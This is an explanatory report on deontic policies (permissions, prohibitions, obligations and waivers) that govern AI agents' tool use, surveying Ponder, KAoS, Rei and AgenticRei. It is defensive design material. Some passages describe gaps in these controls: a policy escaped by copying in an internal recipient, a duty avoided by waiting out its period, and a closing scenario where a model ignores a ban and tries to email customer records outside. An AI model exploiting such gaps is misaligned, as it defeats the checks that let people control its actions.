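# Deontic policies for AI agents: permissions, prohibitions, obligations and waivers

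## What are the four kinds of policy, and how do they bound an agent's actions?

A deontic policy is a rule about what a software agent may do, must not do, must do, or no longer has to do. Administrators keep the rule outside the agent's code, in a form that other software can read, so they can change it without rewriting the agent. The word "deontic" comes from the Greek for what is binding, and logicians use it for the study of duty and permission.

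An agent, in this setting, is a program that chooses its own next step in the course of a task. Agents built on language models take those steps through tools: functions that the surrounding software exposes to the model, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or paying an invoice. The model writes out a request to call a tool, and a separate program carries the request out. That leaves room for a check in between. Software placed there can compare the request with a list of rules and let it through or turn it down. (Reinforcement learning has an unrelated use of the word "policy", for the learned function that selects a system's actions.)

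The approach comes from the management of large computer networks, where one set of managers might look after hundreds of thousands of devices and programs. Moffett and Sloman (1994), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, observed that many systems build their policies into the implementation, so a new release can change a policy without anyone realising. They proposed treating each policy as a separate object that a manager can create, look up and destroy. They also required a policy to persist, so a rule that the door stays shut after six o'clock is a policy, but the order "Shut the door!" is not, because it ends once the door is shut.

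### Four rules for one agent

Suppose a small firm runs an agent that looks after its calendar, post and invoices.

A permission, or positive authorization (A+), allows an agent to take an action without requiring it. For example, an agent that is permitted to read the office calendar breaks no rule if it never does.

The agent must not send customer records to anyone outside the firm. This is a negative authorization (A−), or prohibition.

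A positive obligation (O+) requires the agent to act, usually after a certain event (the trigger). For example, the agent must tell the accounts clerk when a payment fails. An agent can break a positive obligation by doing nothing.

The rule that the agent need not tell the clerk about failed payments under five pounds is a negative obligation (O−), or waiver. A waiver cancels a requirement, entirely or for some range of cases, so it has no effect without one. It is also much weaker than a prohibition, because an agent that reports a failed payment of two pounds has done something unnecessary but not wrong.

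An agent can be authorized to do something without being obliged to do it, or obliged without being authorized. Moffett and Sloman illustrate this with two network managers. One runs a public network and has the authority to perform any management operation on it. The other runs the network at Imperial College London and has a duty to report regularly to his users on the state of the academic machines attached to the public network. The public network's manager could produce this report but has no obligation to, while the college's manager must produce it but has no authority to read the data, so under these two policies alone no report appears. A further policy could either oblige the public network's manager to generate the report and pass it on, or authorize the college's manager to read the status himself. Moffett and Sloman conclude that an action happens only where one party is the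 subject of both a policy that gives the authority to act and a policy that causes the act.

A permission allows an action without requiring it, and an obligation requires an action without necessarily permitting it. This distinction is easy to miss with agents built on language models, because a user's request tends to be read as both an obligation and a permission. For example, "Clear out my inbox" gives an agent a task, but a policy can separately determine whether the agent may delete mail.

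### Where the vocabulary came from

Moffett and Sloman gave their policies four "modalities": permitting, forbidding, requiring and deterring. They called the first two authority policies and the other two imperatival policies, with obligation as the most common form of imperative. They said they had not seen this division in discussions of policy outside computing, and suspected that only an automated system could force "such a simple dichotomy" onto a complicated world.

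Emil Lupu and Sloman continued to use the scheme at Imperial College later in the 1990s, with the abbreviations A+, A−, O+ and O−. The group then built Ponder, a language for writing such policies. Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari, in *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*, rate it the broadest, most influential and most widely deployed of the rule-based policy languages. A Ponder permission names a subject (who acts), a target (what the action is done to), an action and a condition. One example lets professors read their students' exercise files between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., Monday to Friday.

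Ponder was used mainly for networks and distributed systems. Two other frameworks applied the same ideas to software agents. One of them, KAoS, came out of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, with funding from the American defence research agency DARPA and from NASA. Its developers tried it on simulated coalition military operations and on plans for a flying robot that would help astronauts aboard spacecraft. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) defines a policy as a statement that enables or constrains some type of action by one or more actors, in relation to aspects of the situation. Authorizations permit or forbid an action. Obligations require an action or waive the requirement. KAoS uses these four types to build features for which other languages add special mechanisms, such as delegating a power from one agent to another. In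 2003, KAoS could represent obligations and check them for conflicts, but it could enforce only authorizations.

The other framework, Rei, was designed for pervasive computing, in which phones, printers and other devices in the same place need rules for what they may request of each other. It expresses policies as rights, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, and attaches them to actors through logical rules. For example, `has(Var, right(examineStudent, professor(Var)))` gives every professor the right to examine students. Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues compare the three systems in *Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning* and note that Rei's engine can determine whether an actor has a right or a duty, but has no mechanism for blocking unauthorised actions or bringing about required ones.

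The terms line up as follows.

| Kind of policy | Moffett and Sloman | Ponder | KAoS | Rei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission (A+) | positive authority, "permitting" | positive authorization | positive authorization | right |
| Prohibition (A−) | negative authority, "forbidding" | negative authorization | negative authorization | prohibition |
| Obligation (O+) | positive imperatival, "requiring" | obligation | positive obligation | obligation |
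| Waiver (O−) | no equivalent | no equivalent | negative obligation | dispensation |
| Refrain policy | negative imperatival, "deterring" | refrain | not one of the four types | not one of the four types |

### Two meanings of "negative obligation"

The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse because "negative obligation" has different meanings in the literature. In the Imperial College work, it is a duty *not* to act. Moffett and Sloman contrast "X is obliged" to achieve a goal with X is "obliged not" to achieve it. Lupu and Sloman's O− has the same sense, and Ponder later introduced the name "refrain policy" for this kind of rule. In KAoS, a negative obligation means that the agent has no duty to act but still may. Rei's dispensation has the same meaning as in KAoS.

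The minus sign negates the action in the older usage (a duty not to perform it) and the duty itself in the newer one (no duty to perform it).

The two readings give different results when a positive and a negative obligation cover the same action. Under the older reading, the agent must both perform the action and not perform it, so it is in breach whatever it does. Under the KAoS reading, which Uszok and colleagues describe as being "both required and not required" to perform the action, the agent can safely perform it, because doing so satisfies the requirement and the waiver doesn't forbid it. The conflict must still be resolved to determine whether an agent that does nothing is at fault.

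A negative obligation in KAoS is a waiver, whereas the nearest construct in Ponder tells the subject to hold back. Tonti and colleagues blur this difference when they match Rei's four concepts with positive and negative authorization and positive and negative obligation "in KAoS and Ponder". Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari present the waiver as the typical meaning of negative obligation in network management systems, but Moffett and Sloman's paper, which they cite as one of the origins of the field, does not support this. The waiver sense is more useful for agents, since a system that imposes duties while an agent is running also needs a way to lift them. This report uses "negative obligation" and "O−" in that sense from this point on.

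### Who enforces a refrain policy

A refrain policy and a prohibition can have the same content, such as "The agent must not email customers on Sundays", but they differ in who must ensure that the rule is followed.

In Moffett and Sloman's design, the agent reads the imperatival policies and starts actions accordingly. A separate reference monitor intercepts every action and lets it proceed only if the authority policies allow it. Because the monitor enforces prohibitions, they work even when the agent doesn't know the rule, misreads it or tries to get round it. A refrain policy depends on the agent to follow it. If the agent disregards the policy, the monitor still lets the action proceed, because the authority policies allow it. Ponder divides enforcement in the same way. An access controller near the target applies authorization policies by accepting or rejecting requests, and a policy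 management component near the subject interprets obligation policies as events occur.

A refrain policy deters an agent from acting without removing its authority to act, which is useful mostly where somebody should keep a power in reserve. Moffett and Sloman describe a senior manager who delegates control of some resources to subordinates. He keeps his authority over the resources, but a negative imperative deters him from using it unless a subordinate fails. A prohibition would remove that authority, so he could not step in during an emergency. Moffett and Sloman do not count "authorised but deterred" as a conflict, though they add that it is poor practice to leave people with powers they do not need.

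They also write that, when people have conflicts of interest, negative imperatives are well known to have often failed to prevent the conduct they were aimed at, and it may be necessary to remove the authority itself. They assumed that automated managers don't have this problem, because a program is "well behaved" and always does what its imperatives specify, whereas a human being may refuse. That was reasonable in 1993, when an automated manager was a script, but a language model may still fail to follow an instruction. A line in a model's standing instructions that tells it never to email customers on Sundays therefore works as a refrain policy, while a check in the mail tool that rejects Sunday messages works as a prohibition. Many people who deploy agents write the instruction and believe they have a prohibition.

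### The logic underneath

Standard deontic logic, which grew out of work by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in the 1950s, needs only one basic notion. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*", and the other two follow:

- *p* is forbidden when its absence is obligatory: F*p* = O¬*p*
- *p* is permitted when its absence is not obligatory: P*p* = ¬O¬*p*

Together, the two lines imply that P*p* is equivalent to ¬F*p*, so an action is permitted exactly when it is not forbidden. After a waiver, *p* is no longer obligatory (¬O*p*), so by the second definition its absence is permitted (P¬*p*) and the agent may leave it undone. A further principle is that whatever is obligatory is permitted (O*p* → P*p*), or equivalently, that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

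The four kinds of policy match these formulas quite well. For an action *a*, a permission corresponds to P*a*, a prohibition to F*a*, an obligation to O*a* and a waiver to ¬O*a*. There are three exceptions.

A refrain policy is written O¬*a*, a duty not to do *a*. This is also the definition of F*a*, so a refrain policy and a prohibition are the same in the logic. That is not a flaw, because the logic covers only what ought to be the case, and the difference between the two is one of engineering.

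The logic also holds that whatever is obligatory is permitted, so a duty to do something forbidden is a contradiction. In firms and policy databases, such duties arise routinely because people issue incompatible policies. For example, one administrator requires the accounts supervisor to sign all approved cheques, another forbids the supervisor to sign cheques, and the database stores both records. A policy system therefore has to allow for such conflicts and provide a way to resolve them.

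Ponder, KAoS and Rei all store permissions explicitly, although under the logical definition, where permitted means not forbidden, a system could work them out from a list of prohibitions. They do so mainly because a list of rules is finite and the people who write it cannot foresee everything. Suppose an administrator has written forty prohibitions for an agent, and a developer then connects a tool that transfers money, which none of the forty covers. Under the logical definition, the agent may now transfer money, although nobody decided that it should. Philosophers call the absence of a prohibition weak permission, and permission that somebody has granted strong permission. Administrators who care about what an agent can reach generally want strong permission.

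Explicit permissions can also be ranked and edited. A KAoS policy carries a priority and the time of its last update, so a permission can take precedence over an older or lower-ranking prohibition, and an administrator can find it, narrow it or delete it. If an action is permitted only because no policy prohibits it, somebody has to write a prohibition to withdraw that permission.

Explicit lists of permissions can also leave out permissions the agent needs. For example, permission to issue a customer's refund is of little use to an agent that isn't permitted to look up the order. Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues (2025) address this problem for a designer who gives an agent a finite set of explicit permissions and expects them to determine everything it may do. They propose a formal mechanism that infers further permissions from the explicit ones and facts about the situation. The agent may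 act only if it has an explicit or inferred permission. Standard deontic logic, by contrast, derives permission from the absence of a prohibition.

In the 1990s, security researchers tried using deontic logic directly to express confidentiality rules and find conflicts between policies. Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari write that logic-based languages in general are expressive and easy to analyze, but require a strong mathematical background and don't always translate into efficient software. Most policy systems kept only the vocabulary of deontic logic.

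### When no policy applies

A store of explicit permissions and prohibitions may permit an action, forbid it, do both (a conflict), or not mention it. When an agent proposes an unmentioned action, the default mode decides whether it is allowed. The mode either forbids every action that lacks a permission or permits every action that lacks a prohibition.

The two modes have rather loaded names. Tonti and colleagues call them "tyranny" and "democracy". Other writing on KAoS uses "tyrannical" and "laissez-faire". Business-rule specialists speak of a "dark world" and a "light world". These terms appear in proposed text for *SBVR 1.0 FTF*, part of the work of the Object Management Group, an industry standards body, on a common vocabulary for business rules.

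OMG chose light because it judged that this suits the large majority of business problems. It makes an exception for resources that people regard as especially sensitive, dangerous, scarce or valuable, where it makes sense to grant access explicitly. This division is sensible for rules that guide employees. For most AI agents, however, it favors granting access explicitly, because the things worth connecting to an agent, such as accounts, customer files and production servers, largely fall under OMG's exceptions.

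The choice of default also changes what the explicit policies are for. *Forms of Policy*, a short outline from the University of Kent, says that writing permissions implies that some constraint already exists, while writing prohibitions implies that behaviour was otherwise free. Under a tyrannical default, permissions define most of what the agent may do, and a prohibition is worth writing only to make an exception to a broader permission (the agent may read all project files, but not the salary file). Under a laissez-faire default, permissions make the exceptions. One access-control scheme that Moffett and Sloman describe has no explicit prohibitions. Everything starts out forbidden at low priority, every explicit policy is a permission at high priority, and two permissions can never contradict each other. However, an administrator can't permit access to all the project files and then prohibit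 access to one, and has to build the exception into the permission instead.

Frameworks differ in whether and where they let an administrator set the default for actions that no policy mentions. Ponder had no way to state one at the time of Tonti and colleagues' comparison, so one implementation might permit such an action and another forbid it under the same policies. KAoS attaches a default to each domain, a named group of agents, people or machines that may be nested inside a larger group. If an agent belongs to several domains whose defaults disagree, the component that guards the agent adopts the default of the domain with the highest priority.

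Obligations have no such switch. If no policy requires an action, the agent has no duty to perform it, under either default.

### What is left for the agent to do

These policies govern what an agent may or must do, but its actions also depend on what it can do. *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2004), by Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, most of whom worked on KAoS, combines the two in one model. The paper is about adjustable autonomy, meaning systems in which people can raise or lower a machine's independence while it works. It treats autonomy as having a descriptive dimension, which covers what an agent is capable of doing by itself, and a prescriptive dimension, which covers what policies allow or require it to do. Giving an agent more autonomy can therefore mean improving its tools or skills, or changing its policies.

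The model consists of sets of actions:

- *Potential* actions are all those that the system has a description of, across every situation. An action outside this set is one that no policy can refer to.
- *Possible* actions are the potential ones that somebody, not necessarily this agent, could carry out in the present circumstances.
- *Performable* actions are those that a given agent has the ability and the resources to carry out. Some actions are performable only jointly, by two or more parties.
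- *Permitted* actions are those that the authorization policies, together with the default mode, allow the agent.
- *Obligated* actions are those that obligation policies currently require of it, less any that have been waived.

Two more sets come from combining these:

available = possible ∩ permitted

achievable = available ∩ performable

An action is available to an agent if the world and the rules allow it, and achievable if the agent is also able to perform it.

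An agent has absolute freedom when no policy constrains it, so everything possible is permitted and nothing is required. It has absolute capability when it can do everything possible by itself, and absolute autonomy when it has both. A free agent without capability can do little, even though no policy stops it. Policies are the only limit on a capable agent that lacks freedom. As agents become more capable, the performable set grows towards the possible set, so limiting their actions depends more on the permitted set.

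The sets also show in what sense policies "bound" an agent. Call the actions that the agent actually performs, unaided, its conduct. An agent that breaks no rule and neglects no duty must satisfy

obligated ⊆ conduct ⊆ achievable

Permissions and prohibitions determine which actions an agent may take. Obligations determine which it must take, and waivers release it from some of those obligations. The agent may choose whether to take any other permitted action. The formula describes a compliant agent only at a given moment, because policies take effect and lapse, and an obligation may have an hour or a week left to run. If an obligated action lies outside the achievable set, the agent cannot satisfy both halves of the formula and so cannot comply.

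### A worked example

Take the small firm's agent again, with ten invented actions and a tyrannical default.

| | Action | Possible | Permitted | Performable alone | Obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read an incoming invoice | yes | yes | yes | |
| 2 | Draft a reply to a supplier | yes | yes | yes | |
| 3 | Log each invoice received | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | Release a large payment, which takes two signatures | yes | yes | no | |
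| 5 | Scan paper invoices in the post room | yes | yes | no | |
| 6 | Tell the bank about a suspected forgery | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | Delete an invoice | yes | no | yes | |
| 8 | Sign a contract with a new supplier | yes | no | no | |
| 9 | Fetch records from the old ledger, now switched off | no | yes | no | |
| 10 | Pay through a bank connection not yet installed | no | no | no | |

Of the potential actions 1 to 10, only 1 to 8 are possible. The agent has permission for 1 to 5 and for 9. The permission for 9 remains because somebody forgot to remove it when the old ledger went out of service. The agent can perform 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 by itself, and it is obliged to perform 3 and 6.

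The available actions are those that are both possible and permitted, which are actions 1 to 5. Action 9 is permitted but impossible because the ledger is gone. The agent can perform actions 1 to 3 alone, so these are the achievable actions. Actions 4 and 5 require help, one from a second signatory and the other from someone who can act physically.

The agent can fulfil duty 3, and does so by logging its invoices, but it can't lawfully fulfil duty 6. It has an email tool and the bank's address, but no permission to write to the bank. If it sends the message, it acts without authority (and a working enforcement point will block the attempt); if it doesn't, it neglects a duty. The agent can't lawfully resolve this by itself. The fault is in the policies, and someone with authority over them has to fix it.

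One repair is to permit action 6. The available set becomes 1 to 6 and the achievable set becomes 1, 2, 3 and 6, which includes both duties. The other repair is to waive duty 6. The achievable set stays the same, but the obligated set shrinks to 3, so the agent can comply again. The first repair gives the firm an agent that can write to its bank, while the second leaves nobody looking out for forgeries.

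Switching the default to laissez-faire would also remove the difficulty, provided that nobody had explicitly forbidden action 6. All eight possible actions would become available, and the agent could achieve 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. Its duty to the bank would then be lawful, but so would deleting invoices, because no one had prohibited it.

Granting permission does not make every unachievable duty achievable. If the firm obliged the agent to release large payments (action 4), the agent would already have permission but would lack a second signatory. If the duty were to fetch records from the old ledger (action 9), the firm would have to waive it or get the ledger working. The agent has neither permission nor the ability to sign supplier contracts (action 8), so permission alone would not let it fulfil a duty to sign them. An unmet obligation is therefore worth checking against the possible, permitted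 and performable sets, one at a time, before any policy is changed.

The firm might also hand duty 6 to the accounts clerk, who is allowed to write to the bank. In Moffett and Sloman's network example, the manager with the authority could likewise take over the job of producing the report. This means a waiver for the agent and a new obligation for the clerk. For the forgeries still to come to light, the firm probably also needs a third policy obliging the agent to tell the clerk what it has found.

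## What does a policy apply to, and when is it in force?

A colleague would understand the rule "Tell the accounts clerk when a payment fails", but software that checks an agent needs more. It has to know which agents the rule covers, which payments count, how soon the clerk must hear and whether the rule still holds next year. KAoS gets some of these answers by having administrators fill in a fixed sentence. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, give it as:

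> [Actor] is [constrained] to perform [controlled action] which has [any attributes]

The second slot takes one of the four kinds of policy: permitted, forbidden, required or not required. The controlled action is a class of actions, such as radio transmissions or movements. The attributes narrow this class, for example to transmissions with a certain destination.

### Filling in the sentence

The actor can be:

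- an individual, such as Robot32
- a role or class, such as every producer of weather reports, or the members of Team A
- everyone except an individual, such as any robot but Robot324
- everyone outside a class, such as any robot that is not a Pioneer (a particular model).

*An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes two ways to define a group. Somebody can list its members in a registry, or a shared property, such as a credential or a location, can determine who belongs. A list changes only when somebody edits it, while a group like "all robots within 50 feet of me" changes as the robots move. Exceptions work similarly, because "any robot but Robot324" includes robots that the owner buys next year. This is cautious in a prohibition, but in a permission it gives new robots a power that nobody considered giving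 them.

Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) write in *KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services* that KAoS policies don't use conditional rules and rely instead on a description of the action. For example, "If a message is going outside the company, block it" becomes "Staff may not send messages outside the company", and the policy covers any action that fits the description. Small errors in the description therefore change what the policy covers.

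When an attribute has several values, it is easy to choose wrongly between "all" and "some". In their 2003 paper, Uszok and colleagues printed a policy that forbids members of a domain called Arabello-HQ to send unencrypted messages to outsiders. The code describes the forbidden action as an unencrypted communication whose destinations *all* lie outside the domain. If one message can have several recipients, a member can escape the ban by copying in a colleague, because one destination is then inside the domain. Forbidding unencrypted messages with *some* destination outside the domain would prevent this. Permissions need "all" instead, because a policy that allows a radio transmission when some receiver has a security clearance would let receivers without clearance listen too.

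A policy writer can also attach a condition to the wrong thing. *Rule-based and Ontology-based Policies* (Toninelli, Bradshaw and colleagues) describes an imagined airport that lets travellers use a printer if they are flying with a SkyTeam airline and are in the area of gates 31 to 57. The paper's coded version limits the users to SkyTeam customers and the printers to those at gates 31 to 57, but it doesn't limit where the traveller is. It would therefore let a SkyTeam customer at gate 5 send a document to the printer at gate 40.

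### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

| Condition | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectivity | Is the policy in force at all? | from 1 March to 31 May |
| Applicability | Does this action or case fall under it? | payments over £500 |
| Trigger | Has the duty arisen? | the bank rejects a payment |
| Deadline | By when must the agent act? | within four hours |

Permissions and prohibitions need only effectivity and applicability. An obligation can have all four.

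Jung and colleagues define effectivity as the conditions that determine when a policy is in or out of force. An authority may switch a policy on or off, or agents may bind themselves to some policies for as long as their agreement lasts. Some current software states these conditions in a separate rule. Eclipse EDC's *Policy Engine*, which documents a system for sharing data under contract, describes an "InForce" policy that specifies the period in which an agreement holds.

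The basic KAoS sentence covers applicability, and obligations add a trigger. The sentence has no slot for effectivity or a deadline, and Uszok and colleagues list handling time among their future work. When a condition has no slot of its own, policy writers tend to put it in another one, which can change what the policy means.

The deadline for a duty is different from the period for which a policy is in force. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a prototype that applies Rei's policy language to agents built on language models. In one example, a payments agent must report certain large transactions to FinCEN, the American financial-crimes agency, within 15 days. If somebody enters the 15 days as the period for which the policy is in force, the duty no longer exists on day 16, and the agent can avoid filing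 by waiting. If the 15 days are a deadline, the duty still exists on day 16 and is overdue. The University of Kent outline avoids this confusion by separating the conditions that enable an obligation, which can be a start and an end, from the conditions under which it is satisfied or violated.

AgenticRei has a component that registers each obligation with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. But in the printed policy, the 15 days appear only in a comment. A reasoner ignores comments, so the component has to get the figure from somewhere else, and the two copies can become inconsistent.

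A trigger can be mistaken for a deadline. One of the KAoS examples reads "When two hours have elapsed, the operator must terminate the transmission." The two hours are the trigger, so the duty begins at the two-hour mark and has no deadline. An operator who is still transmitting after three hours can claim to be about to stop. "The operator must terminate the transmission within two hours of starting it" creates the duty at the start and puts the operator in breach if the transmission is still running after two hours. If the author wants the operator to stop promptly at two hours, the policy needs both a trigger at two hours and a deadline a minute or so later.

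**Trigger written as applicability.** Another KAoS policy requires a robot to notify its teammates when it fails. The failure is the trigger, and the notification is the controlled action. If an author includes the failure in the description of the action, the policy applies to "notifications by failed robots" and misses a failed robot that sends none. Software can test applicability when an agent proposes an action, but it has to test a trigger whenever the relevant event occurs, even if the agent does nothing. Once the trigger fires, the remaining issue is how to enforce the obligation.

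Writing effectivity (when a policy is in force) as applicability (what it applies to) is mostly harmless in a prohibition. "No refunds in March" rules out the same refunds whether March is the period in force or a restriction on the refund's date. In an obligation, the choice can change the deadline. Suppose that in March the agent must log each invoice within five days of receiving it, and an invoice arrives on the evening of 31 March. If March is the period in force, the agent has until 5 April. If March restricts the date of the logging, the agent has only until midnight, because an entry made on 1 April doesn't count.

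### Past events, current state and place

KAoS can make a policy depend on what has happened before. A history condition names an actor, an action, a minimum number of occurrences and a period. The example that Uszok and colleagues give is a ban on system access for anyone with two or more failed logons in the last five days. At time *t*, the ban covers a person if

(number of failed logons between *t* − 5 days and *t*) ≥ 2

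The five-day period moves forward with time. Someone who fails at 9 a.m. on Monday and again at 9 a.m. on Thursday loses access on Thursday. They regain it at 9 a.m. on Saturday, when Monday's failure becomes more than five days old, without anyone changing the policy.

The KAoS template tests whether at least a given number of events have occurred, so a policy author has to rewrite an upper limit as a prohibition. For example, "at most three refunds in 24 hours" becomes a ban on refunds for any agent that has made at least three in the last 24 hours. The template counts actions of one kind and can't specify their order, so it can't express a rule about a sequence of events.

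KAoS checks actions with a component called a guard, which relies on a plug-in monitor for the history of particular actions. If the monitor loses its records, its count of failed logons falls to zero and people locked out for failed logons regain access. By contrast, an agent that may issue refunds only after ten supervised ones would lose that permission if the records were lost. So it is safer to make a permission depend on a record of good behavior than to make a prohibition depend on a record of violations.

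State conditions make a policy depend on the current situation. A policy about how often to issue weather reports might apply only when the weather state is "Bad Weather", and another only when the temperature is above 75 and the sunlight is bright. Someone has to decide what counts as bad weather, and a sensor or database has to report it.

A state condition, such as stormy weather, can switch a policy on and off several times a day, so it resembles effectivity, the period when a policy is in force. KAoS words the condition as "This policy applies when…". Whether the condition is called effectivity makes no difference for a prohibition. For an obligation, the policy writer has to decide whether a duty that arose during a storm still holds after the storm ends.

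Spatial conditions limit where an agent may act, or where it must be in relation to something else. KAoS applications have required a robot to stay to the right of an astronaut, kept robots out of an area and limited the power of radio transmissions within a political zone. A spatial reasoning component represents regions as polygons and calculates distances, directions and lines of sight. It also translates between points of view, since what is on one party's right may be on the other's left. An agent can stop complying with a rule about relative position without doing anything, as when the astronaut turns round and a stationary robot on the right is now on the left.

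### Attributes that must match one another

Many ordinary rules compare two things. For example, employees may not use another department's printers, and a robot may ask for help only from current members of its own team. The printer rule doesn't name a department, because the right one depends on who is printing.

KAoS had trouble with such rules because it uses OWL, the Web Ontology Language, for its policies. An ontology names individuals, classes and properties and states facts about them in a form that a program can reason with. In an example from Bradshaw and colleagues, Woman is a subclass of Person, so a woman inherits whatever properties a person has. OWL can restrict an attribute to a fixed class, such as "printers that belong to Sales". But it has no variables, as Toninelli and colleagues point out, so it can't express "the same department as the user, whichever that is".

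A firm with twelve departments could write twelve policies, one for each, but writing separate policies doesn't work when nobody knows the values in advance. In another of the airport examples, Alice lets other travellers copy her music files while they are in the same place as her, and that place changes whenever she moves.

The KAoS developers added a reasoner for "role-value maps", which compare the values at the ends of two chains of properties. One chain might lead from the print job to the user and on to the user's department, and the other from the print job to the printer and on to its owner. The reasoner can test whether:

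- the two sets of values are equal
- one set contains all of the other
- they have at least one value in common
- they have no value in common.

Uszok and colleagues describe how KAoS first tests the part of the description that OWL can express, then looks up and compares the remaining values. To recognize a "loop communication", in which a program sends a message to itself, KAoS checks whether the source is also among the destinations. The same method can restrict a calculation's results to the parties that supplied the data.

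Comparing two values in one print job is easy. It is much harder to determine whether every action under one policy also falls under another, which an administrator would like to know before any action takes place. OWL-DL, the version of OWL that KAoS used, is restricted enough that a reasoner can always answer this question. Role-value maps come from an older system, KL-ONE, for which Manfred Schmidt-Schauss proved in 1989 that no procedure can answer it in every case. Role-value maps therefore let KAoS express more when checking individual actions, but somewhat weakened its analysis of policies.

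Rei, by contrast, allows variables. Its version of Alice's policy has, in effect, the condition that Alice and the requester are both at place L. But Rei's engine can't reason about the policies themselves, so a traveller can't ask which policies govern the printer and has to try to print and see what happens.

Obligations also use matching. When a message is secret, the agent must log *that* message, and when a payment fails, it must report *that* payment. Without a match between the trigger and the required action, the agent could satisfy the second obligation by reporting any payment.

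### Rules about whole classes

An ontology lets one policy cover many kinds of thing. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a ban on reading protected health information (PHI), the US legal term for identifiable medical data. The policy names only the class PHI. A separate hospital ontology might state that a pediatric oncology record is a kind of health record, and that a health record is a kind of PHI. When AgenticRei loads the ontology, its reasoning engine works out every such chain and stores the results, including that a pediatric oncology record is PHI. When an agent later asks to read such a record, the interception software attaches the file's type to the request, and the engine finds that the ban applies. The ban also covers treatment plans and genetic test results if the ontology places them under PHI.

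Joshi and colleagues claim that in AgenticRei the ban also applies automatically to any subclass later added to the ontology, with no change to the rule. If the rule used a list of types instead, they write, an unlisted type would be "silently unprotected" until someone noticed and updated the rule.

A ban on protected health information (PHI) applies automatically only to data types that somebody has declared as PHI in the ontology, and only to files labeled with the right type. If a hospital starts to collect sleep data from patients' watches and nobody declares the new type to be a kind of PHI, the ban misses it, just as a list would have. The ban also misses a diagnosis in the body of an email if the interception software labels the email as ordinary correspondence.

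The default mode may block access that the ban misses. AgenticRei's example uses a tyrannical default, so an agent with no relevant permission can't read the watch data. But the ban makes an exception to some broader permission, which may also cover the watch data. Protecting unclassified data therefore depends on narrow permissions. An agent permitted to read everything in a research folder can read any watch data stored there, while an agent permitted to read only files declared anonymous can't.

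A class-level ban saves work. If twenty policies mention PHI, adding one line to the ontology updates them all, while separate lists would need twenty edits. But an error in that line also affects every one of those policies, and a person who deletes a line from the ontology can lift a ban without opening a policy. A firm that controls who may edit its policies therefore also needs to control who may edit its ontology.

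A policy that applies to types of action also requires control over whatever assigns those types. Another AgenticRei policy forbids a payments agent to make "high-value" transactions by itself. Joshi and colleagues argue that this makes the limit on the agent's autonomy part of the policy, so raising the limit requires a recorded policy change. But the printed policy contains no amount, and the interception software labels a transaction as high-value before the policy engine evaluates it. Unless the ontology defines the label by an amount, someone could change what the agent may do without changing the policy, by raising the cut-off in that software from £10,000 to £50,000.

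### Definite answers from incomplete descriptions

OWL makes an "open-world assumption", which means that a statement may be true even if nobody has made it. If a staff list gives no car for Ana, a database query treats her as having none, whereas an OWL reasoner leaves the question open. This suits the web, where no page has all the facts, but a check on an agent's action has to end in yes or no. Suppose a policy permits a transmission if all its receivers have a clearance, and the request lists three receivers who do. A strict OWL reasoner can't confirm that the policy applies, because there might be a fourth, unlisted receiver.

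Uszok and colleagues describe two measures that gave KAoS definite answers. One is to define each controlled action as an intersection, the set of exactly those actions that meet all the listed conditions. The Arabello-HQ policy of 2003 used a weaker definition, in which the controlled action was a *subclass* of unencrypted communications, of actions by members and of actions directed at outsiders. Read strictly, this lets a reasoner infer that every controlled action is an unencrypted communication from a member to an outsider, but not that every such communication is a controlled action. An intersection supports both inferences.

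The other measure is to avoid running a full OWL reasoner when an agent acts. The application sends the guard a description of the proposed action, and the guard goes through the policies in order of priority. For each policy, it checks that every attribute in the description has a value within the permitted range, and then that any values that must match do so. This takes a few milliseconds.

In effect, the guard treats the description as complete. If the description lists three receivers and all of them have a clearance, the guard permits the transmission. If the application leaves out a fourth receiver without a clearance, the guard still gives a definite permission, even though the policy doesn't allow the transmission.

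### One policy at three times

The small firm can now write its rule about failed payments in full:

- **Policy (O+):** The payments agent is required to notify the clerk in charge of the account from which the payment was due.
- **Effectivity:** from midnight at the start of 1 March to midnight at the end of 31 May.
- **Applicability:** payments of more than £500.
- **Trigger:** the bank rejects the payment.
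- **Deadline:** four hours after the rejection.

The clerk is a matching attribute because the right clerk depends on the account. Suppose the bank rejects an £800 payment at 10 a.m. on each of three dates.

| | 27 February | 15 April | 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy in force? | no, not yet | yes | no, it has lapsed |
| Is the payment over £500? | yes | yes | yes |
| Has the bank rejected it? | yes | yes | yes |
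| Does the agent have a duty? | no | yes | no |
| Deadline | none | 2 p.m. | none |

The February rejection creates no duty, even after the policy takes effect on 1 March, because the trigger has to occur while the policy is in force. If the agent has permission to send the message, it may still tell the clerk.

If the agent messages the right clerk at 11:30 a.m. on 15 April, it fulfils the duty. If it messages a different clerk, it still has until 2 p.m. to message the right one, and it is in breach if it misses that deadline. The policy would not have applied if the payment had been for £300, and the duty would not have been triggered if the bank had accepted the original payment. In both cases the policy would still have been in force, but the agent would not have had to message the clerk.

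The difficult case is a rejection at 10 p.m. on 31 May. The policy is in force, the payment is large enough and the trigger has occurred, so the agent has a duty with a deadline of 2 a.m. on 1 June. But the policy lapses at midnight, and none of the four conditions determines whether the duty lapses with it. If it does, the agent can stay silent until midnight without violating the policy. The firm should add a line stating that a duty that arose while the policy was in force remains due after the policy lapses.

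## How are permissions and prohibitions enforced when an agent acts?

Suppose an outside accountant emails the small firm's agent asking for a list of customers. The firm has forbidden the agent to send customer records outside, but the model fails to apply this rule. It outputs a request for the email tool to send the file `customers.csv` to the accountant's address. Two pieces of software between the model and the mail server determine what happens next.

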